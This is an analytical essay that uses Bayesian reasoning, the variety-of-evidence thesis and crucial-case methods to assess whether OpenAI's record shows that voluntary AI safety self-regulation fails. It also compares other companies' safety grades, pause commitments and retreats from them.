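The evidence concerns several OpenAI leaders, not only Altman. Altman allegedly made false statements to the directors, but McGrew reportedly refused the requests for compute, Lightcap signed the exit papers, and several leaders agreed to the timetable for GPT-4o. These last decisions didn't require anyone to lie, and they look like the ordinary choices of managers with a product to ship and a reputation to protect. Managers at another company might well make the same ones.

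Evidence of dishonesty can also support a case against self-regulation that avoids the defender's excuse. A board, a safety team or a published pledge works only if the people running the company give accurate information to those who check on them. Outsiders cannot tell in advance which executives will do so. OpenAI's own directors needed years to reach a view of Altman, and the new board then reached the opposite one. A safeguard that depends on an honest chief executive therefore gives the public little assurance, even when that executive is honest. This version of the argument does not require that rivals' leaders lie, or even that commercial pressure caused OpenAI's failures. Altman had accepted much of it before the crisis, when he said it was important that the board could fire him because "no one person" should be trusted to control AI.

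## Are the events separate evidence or one failure counted several times?

The critics' lists are persuasive partly because they are long. Half a dozen unrelated failures would be strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders do not keep safety promises when money is at stake. But some of the listed events caused others, and a small group of people reported most of them, so the lists may contain less evidence than their length suggests.

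### Can weak arguments add up?

Philosophers of religion have argued about this problem for decades. Some believers concede that no single proof of God's existence succeeds but hold that the proofs are convincing together. The atheist philosopher Antony Flew replied in 1966 that if one leaky bucket cannot hold water, there is "no reason to think that ten can". Alasdair MacIntyre had already written in 1959 that "three fallacious arguments are no better than one".

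In the second edition of *The Existence of God* (2004), Richard Swinburne quotes both men and answers that they treat every argument as an attempted proof, when most evidence only makes a conclusion more probable. In his example, Smith has blood on his hands, stood to gain from Mrs Jones's death, and was near the scene at the time. None of these facts alone makes it probable that he murdered her, but all three together may well do so.

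Two facts about OpenAI's compute pledge together mean that nobody could enforce it. Outsiders could not check whether the company was keeping the pledge, and insiders could not insist on it. Either fact alone would leave open that the other group could enforce the pledge.

Swinburne also objects to what he calls a "divide and rule" technique, in which a critic rejects each argument separately and concludes that nothing is left. A defender of OpenAI could easily do this by pointing out that the wording of the pledge allowed a late delivery of compute, that the company never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and that the directors handled the dismissal badly. Each answer has some force, but a reader still has to ask how likely it is that OpenAI would need so many of them.

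Basil Mitchell, Swinburne's predecessor in his Oxford chair, defended cumulative arguments in 1973 without using probability. *Basil Mitchell* (Brown, 2013) describes how he compared religious belief with the judgments of historians and literary critics, who weigh many disputed considerations against one another. One of his examples was the poet Andrew Marvell, whose poems each have to be interpreted in light of the rest. Critics who think Marvell was hostile to Cromwell have to read one apparently friendly poem as ironic. Their opponents can take that poem at face value, but have to admit that Marvell used irony elsewhere.

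Salib reasoned this way when he used the departures of 2024 to reinterpret the board crisis as a dispute about safety. That is legitimate, but it makes double counting easy, because a crisis interpreted in light of the departures cannot also be independent support for his explanation of them. He double counts more plainly in his closing argument, where he asks readers to explain the departures of Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo, O'Keefe and "the ousted board members". Sutskever was one of those board members, so he appears twice.

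Swinburne, unlike Mitchell, used probability theory. Mealand (1984), in *Philosophy of Rational Belief*, thought he used it overconfidently and relied too much on prior probabilities, which are estimates of how likely a hypothesis is before considering the evidence. A critic of OpenAI can avoid part of this difficulty by estimating only how much the evidence should change people's beliefs, whatever those beliefs were. The estimates will still be rough, but the arithmetic shows where evidence has been counted twice.

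### When likelihood ratios multiply

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds on the hypothesis before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the odds start at 1 to 1 and the ratio is 3, the new odds are 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

For two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, the combined ratio is

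P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | not H) × P(E2 | E1 and H) / P(E2 | E1 and not H).

The second fraction measures what E2 adds for someone who already knows E1. It is guaranteed to equal E2's own ratio only if E1 and E2 are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that learning E1 would not change the probability of E2 for someone who knew whether H was true. Swinburne follows the same procedure in words, taking his arguments in turn and asking how much each adds to the ones before it.

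An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let H be the hypothesis that OpenAI's leaders do not keep safety promises under commercial pressure. Let C be a break between management and the safety staff, which has probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Three events, such as a refusal of compute, a resignation and the closure of a team, each have probability 0.9 if the break has happened and 0.2 if it has not. Given whether the break has happened, the events are independent of one another and of H.

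If H is true, the probability of any one event is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If H is false, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. One event therefore favours H by about 1.8 to 1. Mistakenly treating all three events as separate evidence would mean cubing the unrounded ratio, which gives about 6.1 to 1.

The correct method is to calculate the probability of all three events together. If H is true, this probability is 0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.2³ = 0.4406. If H is false, it is 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.1522, so the ratio is 2.9 to 1.

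| Events observed | Odds for H, multiplying as if independent | Odds for H, computed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.3 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 6.1 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 407 to 1 | just under 3 to 1 |

For someone who began at even odds, three events should raise the probability of H to 74%, while treating them as independent evidence gives 86%. More events could never raise the correct figure above 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, because they are evidence only that the break happened, and the break is three times as probable if H is true as if it is false (0.6 against 0.2).

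In the example, someone who already knew about the break would learn nothing more about H from the events. The public was in roughly that position after 17 May 2024, when Leike announced that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time. On these assumptions, later reports of friction between management and safety staff would have added no evidence for H.

But the assumptions are too strict for some of the real events. After a quarrel, leaders who keep their promises should behave differently from leaders who don't. Suppose that promise-breakers then refuse the safety team compute with probability 0.9, and promise-keepers with probability 0.6. Even for someone who already knows about the quarrel, the refusal favours H by 1.5:1, which raises the combined odds from 3:1 to 4.5:1.

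Some items on the critics' lists add more evidence than others. Unhappy researchers might resign after a quarrel whether or not the leaders keep promises, so resignations add little once the quarrel is known. But a company that had promised compute to a research problem could have kept supplying it while disagreeing with its researchers, so the compute shortage is further evidence about the leaders.

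### Which events caused which

Kahn's sources described a chain of events leading from the board crisis to the end of the Superalignment team. Sutskever lost his influence in the crisis, the team could then no longer win arguments over compute, Leike complained of the shortage as he resigned, and OpenAI closed the team. According to some reports, Sutskever led the team remotely after the crisis, but Kahn's sources said he did not even have access to its work.

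If all of this is right, the crisis, the shortage, Leike's resignation and the closure are stages of the same story, so they should not count as four separate signs of bad faith.

The timing of the shortage is the most doubtful part. Leike's posts fit the majority account, since he wrote that in "the past few months" it had been "getting harder and harder to get this crucial research done". But one of Kahn's six sources said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, the crisis did not cause the shortage, and the shortage is stronger evidence for H, because a quarrel in November 2023 cannot excuse OpenAI for withholding compute in September.

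The team's closure adds little separate evidence, whichever account of it is right. If the resignations led to the closure, it belongs to the same chain of events. OpenAI said the change had begun weeks earlier, which would mean that its leaders were already closing the team while refusing its requests. Either way, the closure and the shortage both reflect the low priority given to the team.

The departures are less tightly connected. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had recently left, and they came from different teams. Kokotajlo and O'Keefe worked on governance, according to Salib, so they did not depend on the Superalignment team's chips. Krueger wrote that she decided to leave hours before she heard about Sutskever and Leike. The compute shortage cannot explain all these departures, but a wider loss of confidence after the board crisis might.

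The exit agreements had threatened vested equity since 2019, so the crisis did not cause them. Mowshowitz argued that they helped Altman survive it by keeping former employees quiet. If so, they contributed indirectly to Sutskever's loss of influence and the events that followed. But former employees would have had only a few days to speak out, and most current staff were demanding Altman's return for reasons that more criticism might not have changed.

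The rushed testing of GPT-4o has no known connection to the crisis. A different team did the testing, and OpenAI's leaders chose the launch date for commercial reasons. Murati took part in both the refusals of compute and the fallback plan for GPT-4o, so the same management was involved. That is no reason to discount the GPT-4o testing, because H is a hypothesis about that management. The two events are independent given H as long as they have no other connection.

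### The same witnesses in several stories

In Swinburne's murder example, the detective would normally learn about the blood, the motive and Smith's whereabouts from separate sources. If one neighbour with a grudge supplied all three clues, the detective would have to consider whether the neighbour had invented them. Similar caution applies to OpenAI, because a few people are the source of several items on the critics' lists.

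Kokotajlo was one of the employees who left, his refusal to sign helped expose the exit agreements, and he was the source of the estimate that nearly half the AGI safety staff had left. He told Vox that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders and their ability to "responsibly handle AGI". Kahn and Salib both repeated this statement, so its appearance in three places is still the testimony of one witness.

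Leike's posts are evidence for the compute shortage, the neglect of safety culture and the reasons for his resignation. Two years later he was also a source for The New Yorker's account of the pledge. Sutskever is the strongest link between the crisis and the later events, because he prompted the move against Altman and lost his influence when it failed. Some of the anonymous insiders who described the shortage to Fortune very probably also spoke to The New Yorker.

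The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy is that more varied evidence gives stronger support. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that it has exceptions. Their model covers scientific instruments but applies equally well to witnesses. Each source is either fully reliable, with probability *r*, or a randomizer that gives a positive report with probability *a* whatever the truth is. Two positive reports about the same fact give stronger support if they come from separate sources than if they come from one source, unless (1 − *r*) × (1 − *a*) is greater than one half.

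The exception arises when an unreliable source would rarely say yes by chance. Two positive reports from such a source suggest that it is reliable, which can strengthen the case more than a report from a second source would. But a disaffected former employee would probably say something bad about OpenAI even if unreliable, so *a*, the chance that an unreliable source says yes, is high. If *a* is one half or more, the exception cannot occur, and a report from a separate witness is always better evidence than another from the same one.

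In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier found it strange to assume that an unreliable source reports at random. They assumed instead that it is consistently biased in one direction. On that assumption, a source who repeats a report adds no new evidence, and Kokotajlo's statement should likewise count only once, although it appeared in three publications.

In their model, a second accusation from the same source can also make the hypothesis less probable. In one example, a hypothesis starts at 50% and predicts two things. Each has a 33% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A source that is 75% likely to be reliable reports that one of them has happened, and the hypothesis rises to 79%. The source then reports the other one too, and the hypothesis falls to 67%. Both things happening would be unlikely even if the hypothesis were true,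 so the two reports are better explained by a source that always says yes.

This reversal probably does not apply to OpenAI, because the alleged failings would not be surprising in a company that breaks its safety promises. But several accusations from one source should still count for less than the same accusations from separate sources. Suppose each of two failings has probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. Suppose also that a source is 75% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable source would accuse OpenAI nine times in ten whether or not the failings occurred. In Claveau and Grenier's model, one accusation then favours H by 1.8 to 1. Two accusations favour it by 3.4 to 1 if they come from separate sources, but only by 2.4 to 1 if they come from the same one.

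The discount does not apply where the evidence is in documents. Piper's account of the exit agreements relied on signed papers, whose terms are the same whether or not the leaker had a grudge. The change in how OpenAI described its compute pledge appears in its own statements. But the evidence for the compute shortage is almost entirely testimony from people who lost the argument over it.

### What a chain of failures can show

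The best reply to the charge of double counting is that the links between the events are themselves evidence. Unrelated failures might be bad luck, but if the failure of one safeguard weakened the next, that would show how a company's protections can fail together. Critics of self-regulation care about this at least as much as about whether OpenAI's leaders keep promises.

Political scientists can support claims of this kind with a method called process tracing. They often study a single war or revolution that nobody can repeat, so they cannot compare many cases. Instead, they set out each step by which a cause is supposed to have produced an outcome, work out what traces each step should have left, and look for those traces in documents, dates and testimony.

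Some traces matter more than others, and the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the main tests. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing proves little. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town, but so were many other people. Passing a "smoking-gun test" strongly supports an explanation, but failing it does little to rule the explanation out. Being caught with the weapon is strong evidence against a suspect, but a guilty person may well avoid being caught with it.

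The chain from the board crisis to the team's closure passes one hoop test fairly well. Sutskever's influence had to fall before the shortage got worse, and five of Kahn's six sources said that access to compute deteriorated after the crisis. There is also direct evidence linking the shortage to Leike's resignation, because he publicly complained about compute as he left. But he also complained about the company's priorities, and might have resigned even with enough chips. OpenAI's claim that the reorganisation had already begun counts against the final link, from his resignation to the team's closure.

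Nobody has produced conclusive evidence for the whole causal chain. The closest is Murati's reported remark to Leike that the compute commitment had never been realistic, which is damaging to OpenAI but suggests a different explanation. If the pledge was unrealistic from the start, the team would have lacked compute even if Sutskever had kept his influence. The team's quarterly compute budgets before and after November 2023 would largely settle which explanation is right, but OpenAI has not published them.

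A causal chain is also less certain than any one of its steps. This one runs from the crisis to Sutskever's loss of influence, then to the refusals, Leike's resignation and finally the closure. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of being right given the steps before it, the whole chain has a 41% chance. Added detail often makes a story sound more convincing, even though each detail is another thing that could be wrong.

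The broader claim that OpenAI's checks tend to fail together is easier to support. Suppose that, once the board has failed, each remaining check fails with probability 0.8 if the checks depend on one another and 0.3 if they do not. The compute pledge and the influence of the safety staff both failed after the board did. (The threat to former employees was already in place, so it does not count here.) The probability of both failures is 0.64 if the checks are connected and 0.09 if they are separate, which favours a connection by about 7 to 1. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show how dependence between the failures can support this claim even while it weakens another.

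The events do not show how they were connected. The board's defeat may have weakened the other checks, or the leaders may have turned towards products and would have overridden any check. If the directors had won, the safety team might have kept its influence in the first case, but in the second that would have depended on whom the directors put in charge.

The evidence suggests that two of OpenAI's safety checks, which looked separate on paper, depended on the same person. OpenAI's public pledge gave the Superalignment team no protected budget, so the team relied on one executive's standing to get its chips. He lost that standing after using the board's main power. This conclusion holds even if the team was short of compute before the crisis, and whether or not anyone was dishonest.

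### What a fair list would include

A list of a company's failures can mislead even when every item is accurate, because its compilers were looking for failures and readers cannot tell from it how many promises the company kept.

Suppose a trustworthy company breaks 10% of its safety promises, an untrustworthy one breaks 30%, and a critic lists five broken promises. Alone, the five breaches favour untrustworthiness by 3⁵, or 243, to 1. If the company made 20 promises and kept the other 15, the ratio falls to 5.6 to 1. If it made 30 and kept 25, the record favours trustworthiness by 2.2 to 1. The same five breaches can therefore support either conclusion, depending on how many promises the company kept. This calculation treats the promises as independent, which makes the critic's case look stronger.

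A fair list from the middle of 2024 would have included several facts in OpenAI's favour:

- The Superalignment team published research despite the shortage.
- No one had found a case in which OpenAI took back vested equity, and it had released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms.
- The company had opened an anonymous hotline for staff two months before the exit agreements became public.
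- OpenAI tested GPT-4o before releasing it and had an older version ready in case the results were alarming.
- Some researchers who worried about AGI stayed at the company.

Kahn's article about the missing compute also covered the team's research and Altman's statements about the exit terms, so its readers would have seen some of this. Other writers tend to drop such details when they reduce an article to one line in a list. OpenAI also scored highest when Wang and colleagues later graded companies on the White House commitments.

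Some of these facts are weak evidence. H concerns promises that conflict with commercial interests, and even an untrustworthy company will keep promises that barely affect those interests, such as providing a hotline. OpenAI changed its exit agreements only after a journalist exposed them, so the change shows that the company responds to publicity, but it is little evidence of how the company behaves when unobserved. The fallback plan for GPT-4o is better evidence because launching the older version would have spoiled an important demonstration, though OpenAI did not have to use the plan.

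An up-to-date list would also need to include Kolter's testimony that his committee twice asked for a delay and met no resistance, and the August 2026 slowdown in training. OpenAI gave something up in both cases, which makes them some of the best evidence in its favour. The list would also need to include the warnings about monitoring that executives reportedly dismissed before the Hugging Face break-in.

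Selection also works against OpenAI's critics, because exit agreements and confidentiality rules have hidden facts unfavourable to the company. People who list the controversies also seem to have preferred widely reported incidents, such as the Sky voice, to more important ones, such as the security weaknesses that Saunders described. A complete record would contain more evidence on both sides, and might look better or worse for OpenAI than the familiar list.

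### How much each event adds

The table below gives rough likelihood ratios for H, the hypothesis that OpenAI's leaders do not keep safety promises under commercial pressure. The ratios are judgments, and other people could reasonably choose different ones. The third column shows what each event adds for someone who already knows the events in the rows above it. Reordering the rows would change the individual figures in that column but should not change their product.

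| Event | Ratio taken alone | Ratio added to the rows above | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute shortage and the reworded pledge | 3 | 3 | The only promise OpenAI probably broke, and the rewording is on record |
| Closure of the Superalignment team | 2 | 1.2 | Mostly the same low priority that produced the shortage |
| Departures of safety staff | 2 | 1.2 | Partly a result of the shortage, though people left other teams too |
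| Board crisis | 1.5 | 1.3 | Adds the directors' complaint about candour, but shares Sutskever as a source |
| Exit agreements | 1.5 | 1.5 | Older than the other events and documented, but no safety promise covered them |
| GPT-4o testing | 1.3 | 1.3 | A different team and no known link to the crisis, but the tests took place |
| Sky voice | 1 | 1 | No bearing on safety promises |

Multiplying the ratios each event has on its own gives about 35 to 1, while multiplying only what each event adds to those already counted gives about 11 to 1. By these estimates, a reader who treats the events as separate evidence overstates the case about threefold. Flew's leaky bucket fairly describes the Sky voice, because multiplying any number of ratios of 1 still gives 1. It does not fit the exit agreements or the GPT-4o testing, which are weak evidence alone but keep nearly all of that weight when combined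 with the rest.

The facts in OpenAI's favour reduce the total further. If they halve the odds, the record favours H by about 5.5 to 1, which would take someone from even odds to a probability of about 85%. More than half of the remaining support for H depends on the compute pledge. If OpenAI published figures showing it had spent the promised compute on superintelligence alignment, the value in the first row would fall to 1 or below, and the other events would leave the odds at about 2 to 1 at most.

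## Can OpenAI's record stand for the whole industry?

The critics' conclusion is about every company that builds advanced AI, so even proof that OpenAI's leaders break safety promises under commercial pressure would not establish it. Critics also need either evidence from other companies or a reason to think that OpenAI's failure predicts failure elsewhere.

### The limit on evidence from one company

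Suppose that nine in ten companies break their safety promises if voluntary governance generally fails, and three in ten do if it generally works. For someone who knows nothing that sets OpenAI apart from other companies, certainty that OpenAI broke its promises favours the claim that voluntary governance generally fails by 3 to 1. Someone who began at even odds would become 75% confident in that claim. Further OpenAI scandals would not raise that figure, because they could only confirm that OpenAI broke its promises, which this person already takes as certain.

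Real evidence falls short of certainty. If it favours OpenAI's failure by L to 1, it favours the general claim by this ratio:

(0.9 × L + 0.1) / (0.3 × L + 0.7)

The rough estimate of 5.5 to 1 for the OpenAI record becomes 2.1 to 1 for the industry. Treating the events as separate evidence inflates the OpenAI figure to 35 to 1 but raises the industry figure only to 2.8 to 1. Double counting therefore badly distorts a verdict on OpenAI but has much less effect on a verdict on the industry.

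Evidence from a second company can move the odds much further. If that company's conduct is independent of OpenAI's and it also fails, the ratio rises from 3 to 9. If it keeps its promises, the ratio falls to 3 × 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and the evidence favours the view that voluntary governance generally works. On these numbers, one rival's good record would outweigh even conclusive evidence that OpenAI failed.

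### Was OpenAI the best-placed company?

Toner and McCauley tried to generalize from this single case. They argued that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI.

Political scientists call this kind of example a crucial case. Harry Eckstein described the idea in *Case Study and Theory in Political Science*, a 1975 essay on when one case can test a general theory. He proposed looking for a case that the theory ought to fit if it fits anything. If the theory fails in such a "most likely" case, there is reason to doubt it in other cases too. A theory also gains a lot of support if it holds where it seemed least likely to. Robert Michels's study of the German Social Democrats before the First World War is a well-known example of a "least likely" case. The party was committed to democracy, yet Michels found that a small group of leaders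 ran it, which suggested that organisations with less interest in democracy would be run by a few leaders too.

Toner and McCauley argue against the theory that AI companies can govern themselves, and they treat OpenAI as the case where it was most likely to hold. The argument is valid in form, but its strength depends more on how well placed OpenAI was to govern itself than on how many scandals it had. Suppose OpenAI was so well placed that it had only a 0.1 chance of failing if voluntary governance generally works, and a 0.7 chance if it generally fails. Its failure would then favour the claim that voluntary governance generally fails by 7 to 1. If OpenAI was badly placed, with chances of 0.6 and 0.95, its failure would favour that claim by only 1.6 to 1.

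In his 2007 re-examination of the method, *Is There a (Viable) Crucial-Case Method?*, John Gerring argued that a single case can count heavily against a theory only if the theory makes a firm prediction about it. The theory that companies can govern themselves makes no firm prediction about OpenAI, because its defenders never said that every structure would work at every company. They can therefore blame OpenAI's design and keep the theory.

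OpenAI may not have been a most likely case, meaning one where voluntary governance should have succeeded if it could succeed anywhere. Such a case needs some prior reason to expect success, and no AI company had made this arrangement work before. Toner and McCauley called OpenAI's structure "unprecedented" and wrote that they had joined the board, Toner in 2021 and McCauley in 2018, cautiously hoping that it could offer a blueprint for others. The expectation of success came from OpenAI's governing documents, which gave the directors the power to dismiss the chief executive but could not give them the loyalty of the staff. First attempts at a new design often fail for reasons that a second attempt would avoid.

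Altman's position was also unusual. Nearly all his employees were ready to follow him to Microsoft, which undercut the board's strongest power, the power to fire him. But this objection is weaker than it looks, because powerful founders are common in the industry. Elon Musk controls xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. Their boards could not remove them for long, whereas OpenAI's board did remove Altman for a few days.

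Other companies may have been better placed than OpenAI. Google DeepMind belongs to a company that can buy chips out of its profits, while OpenAI had to promise returns to outside investors. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and knew its weaknesses. They also gave the power to elect directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Toner and McCauley had inside knowledge only of OpenAI, so their word is good evidence that its structure was promising, but much weaker evidence that it was more promising than any other company's.

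OpenAI was probably a favourable case for self-governance in 2023, at least compared with Meta or xAI, but not clearly the most favourable one. Its failure may deserve somewhat more weight than that of a company picked at random, but it does not have the weight of a crucial case.

### Do all companies face the same incentives?

Saunders gave a different reason for extending the case to the whole industry when he told the Senate that the incentives to hurry apply to every company. If commercial pressure broke OpenAI's safeguards, the same pressure should break its rivals' safeguards, whether or not OpenAI was well placed to resist it.

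AI companies face similar but not identical pressures. A company that depends on venture capital has to impress investors every year or so, and Google does not. Companies under equal pressure can also respond differently because their leaders, owners and staff differ. The claim about incentives would be empty if it attributed every broken promise to incentives and every kept one to luck, because no outcome could count against it.

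A more precise version of the claim can be tested. If competition defeats voluntary safeguards, we would expect companies to keep the promises that barely weaken their position against rivals and drop the ones that would lose them their lead. We would expect this whoever runs the companies, and we would expect some of them to give their rivals' behaviour as the reason.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

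In the most systematic study of whether companies kept their promises, Wang and colleagues graded the 16 signatories of the White House commitments on 30 indicators, using what the companies had published up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, and the whole group settled disagreements.

OpenAI came first, with 25 of 30 indicators, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. The average was 53%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%.

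OpenAI came first in the year of the exit agreements, the resignations and the end of the Superalignment team partly because most of those events had little to do with the White House text, which did not mention boards, exit agreements or the compute pledge. The other reason was the scoring method. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately disclosed about themselves and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They thought this fairer because each company would control its own score, but it also meant that journalists' discoveries could not lower a score.

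They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Their example is Meta, which earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Under the same rule, OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework, although it had closed the Superalignment team in May 2024. It earned another for limiting access to model weights because it had described a service that manages staff permissions. The method did not allow testimony from former employees, so the security weaknesses that Saunders described to the Senate could not count against OpenAI.

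One of OpenAI's five failures was on "empowering trust and safety teams". To earn the point, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. OpenAI failed because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but no such team, not because of Superalignment, as a critic might assume. Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta failed too, and only Google and the smaller company Inflection passed.

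OpenAI also beat Anthropic by only one indicator, and the two scorers had initially disagreed about 117 of the 480 combinations, or roughly seven per company. A slightly different reading of the White House text could have reversed the order of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large for that.

The average of 53% reflects the public evidence available, so it does not show that companies broke nearly half their promises. A zero means that the search found too little public evidence, and the companies had never agreed to publish any on most of the commitments. Some of the points are equally uninformative, such as the full four that Anthropic received for watermarking because it made no models that generate sound or images. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour.

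The results give only mixed support to the precise version of Saunders's claim. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which, as Wang and colleagues observed, the market rewards. But no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, which would hardly have set anyone back against competitors, though the grading was strict enough that a $2 million education fund from Microsoft and OpenAI did not qualify. The companies competing hardest also did better than the rest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. This gap rules out the view that more competition always means worse compliance on paper, but it doesn't show that competition improves conduct, because large companies with policy staff can produce more documents.

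### Grades from the 2026 safety index

A newer comparison does count press reports and employees' complaints. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas on an absolute scale.

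| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Governance and accountability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |

Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each received a D-, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Fortune (2025) reported the same three leaders in the previous edition. At that time, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the low grades on a lack of regulation.

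The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Companies can earn credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, but four of the nine did not answer it. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The reviewers marked Mistral down partly for dismissing risks that they take seriously, so a panel with different views might have given it a better grade.

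The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves and cannot easily tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses too little. The grades are therefore best read as informed opinions about how companies compare.

Read that way, the grades count against treating OpenAI as either the industry's worst company or its best hope. Six of the nine companies did worse. OpenAI is one of only two that have published a whistleblowing policy, though it had been notorious in that area two years earlier and the reviewers found that its record did not live up to the policy. The B for Anthropic's governance weakens Toner and McCauley's premise that no company was better placed than OpenAI, but the grade describes 2026 and their claim concerned the years before.

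### Promises that other companies weakened or kept

Grades mix good intentions, published documents and conduct. A better test of voluntary governance is what happened to particular promises, most importantly the promise to stop.

Several companies had pledged in their safety frameworks to pause development if a model came close to a danger threshold and adequate safeguards were not ready. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of them have since weakened or cancelled that pledge:

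- Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy it undertook only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.
- OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
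- Meta has also retreated from its pause commitments.

The precise version of Saunders's claim predicts this pattern. Pausing alone is the promise that would set a company back the most against its competitors, and four companies with very different owners and leaders all backed away from it. Some made their commitments explicitly conditional on what competitors do. This is close to conclusive evidence that competition weakens voluntary safeguards, and it doesn't depend on Altman's character or on anonymous sources.

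However, the four retreats are not independent evidence, because a pledge that depends on competitors gets weaker whenever a competitor weakens its own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But if one company's retreat makes it easier for the others to follow, voluntary governance can fail across the industry all at once, which is close to what the critics set out to show.

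The companies have a serious argument for the change. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the most dangerous models will come from less careful developers, and the pause may leave everyone worse off. A pledge to stop regardless of what rivals do could therefore be a bad one, and revising it openly is more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it. A company that reserved the right to rewrite its policy also broke no promise by doing so. But a company that will pause only if its rivals do concedes the critics' main point, that its own voluntary restraint is not enough.

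By June 2026 the leading companies were saying something similar. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause. No company offered to stop first, and the institute pointed out that all these offers depended on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms everyone could verify.

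Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments, according to the list Wang and colleagues reproduce. Their safety frameworks were due by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, but according to the institute, neither company had published one by June 2026. This is among the clearest breaches at any AI company because anyone can check it without inside knowledge, yet it has attracted far less attention than ChatGPT's Sky voice.

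xAI, another Seoul signatory, did publish a framework. The reviewers judged its thresholds "effectively non-binding", since no procedure connects a breach to the decision whether to release a model, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Meta, for its part, lost marks for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, the kind of clause that OpenAI gave up in 2024. A company can enforce such an agreement over matters unrelated to AI, but the example shows that OpenAI's exit papers were not a unique aberration.

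Anthropic is the best counterexample. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and kept its voluntary limits even though it lost the contract. Its wider record on military work is less consistent, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on such work between 2024 and 2026. When an interviewer asked about a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system.

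Incentives clearly do not decide everything, or Anthropic would have kept the contract. But the company held to its limits on what customers may do with a model, and not to its limits on how fast it builds the next one. Competition affects the speed of development more directly, and critics have always said self-regulation would fail there.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI then paused some of its training alone, a step these retreats would lead one to doubt any company would take. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and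 delays to frontier research".

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had paused development over safety for the first time. The company had found that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. The framework committed OpenAI to pause at that level until it had better safeguards. On this account, OpenAI followed its voluntary rule as written, although critics had made the company a symbol of broken commitments.

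The dates suggest, though not conclusively, that the Hugging Face break-in was a likelier trigger for the pause than the threshold. The break-in, which also reached four other services, happened in July, while OpenAI dated its finding about Astra to 7 August. If the two-week pause was over by the time of the announcement, it had begun by 4 August, at least three days before that finding, although preliminary evidence about Astra may have come earlier. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its announcement gives the break-in as one of two developments behind the slowdown.

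The pause delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described the safeguards for releasing it. By 11 September, customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had suspended new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

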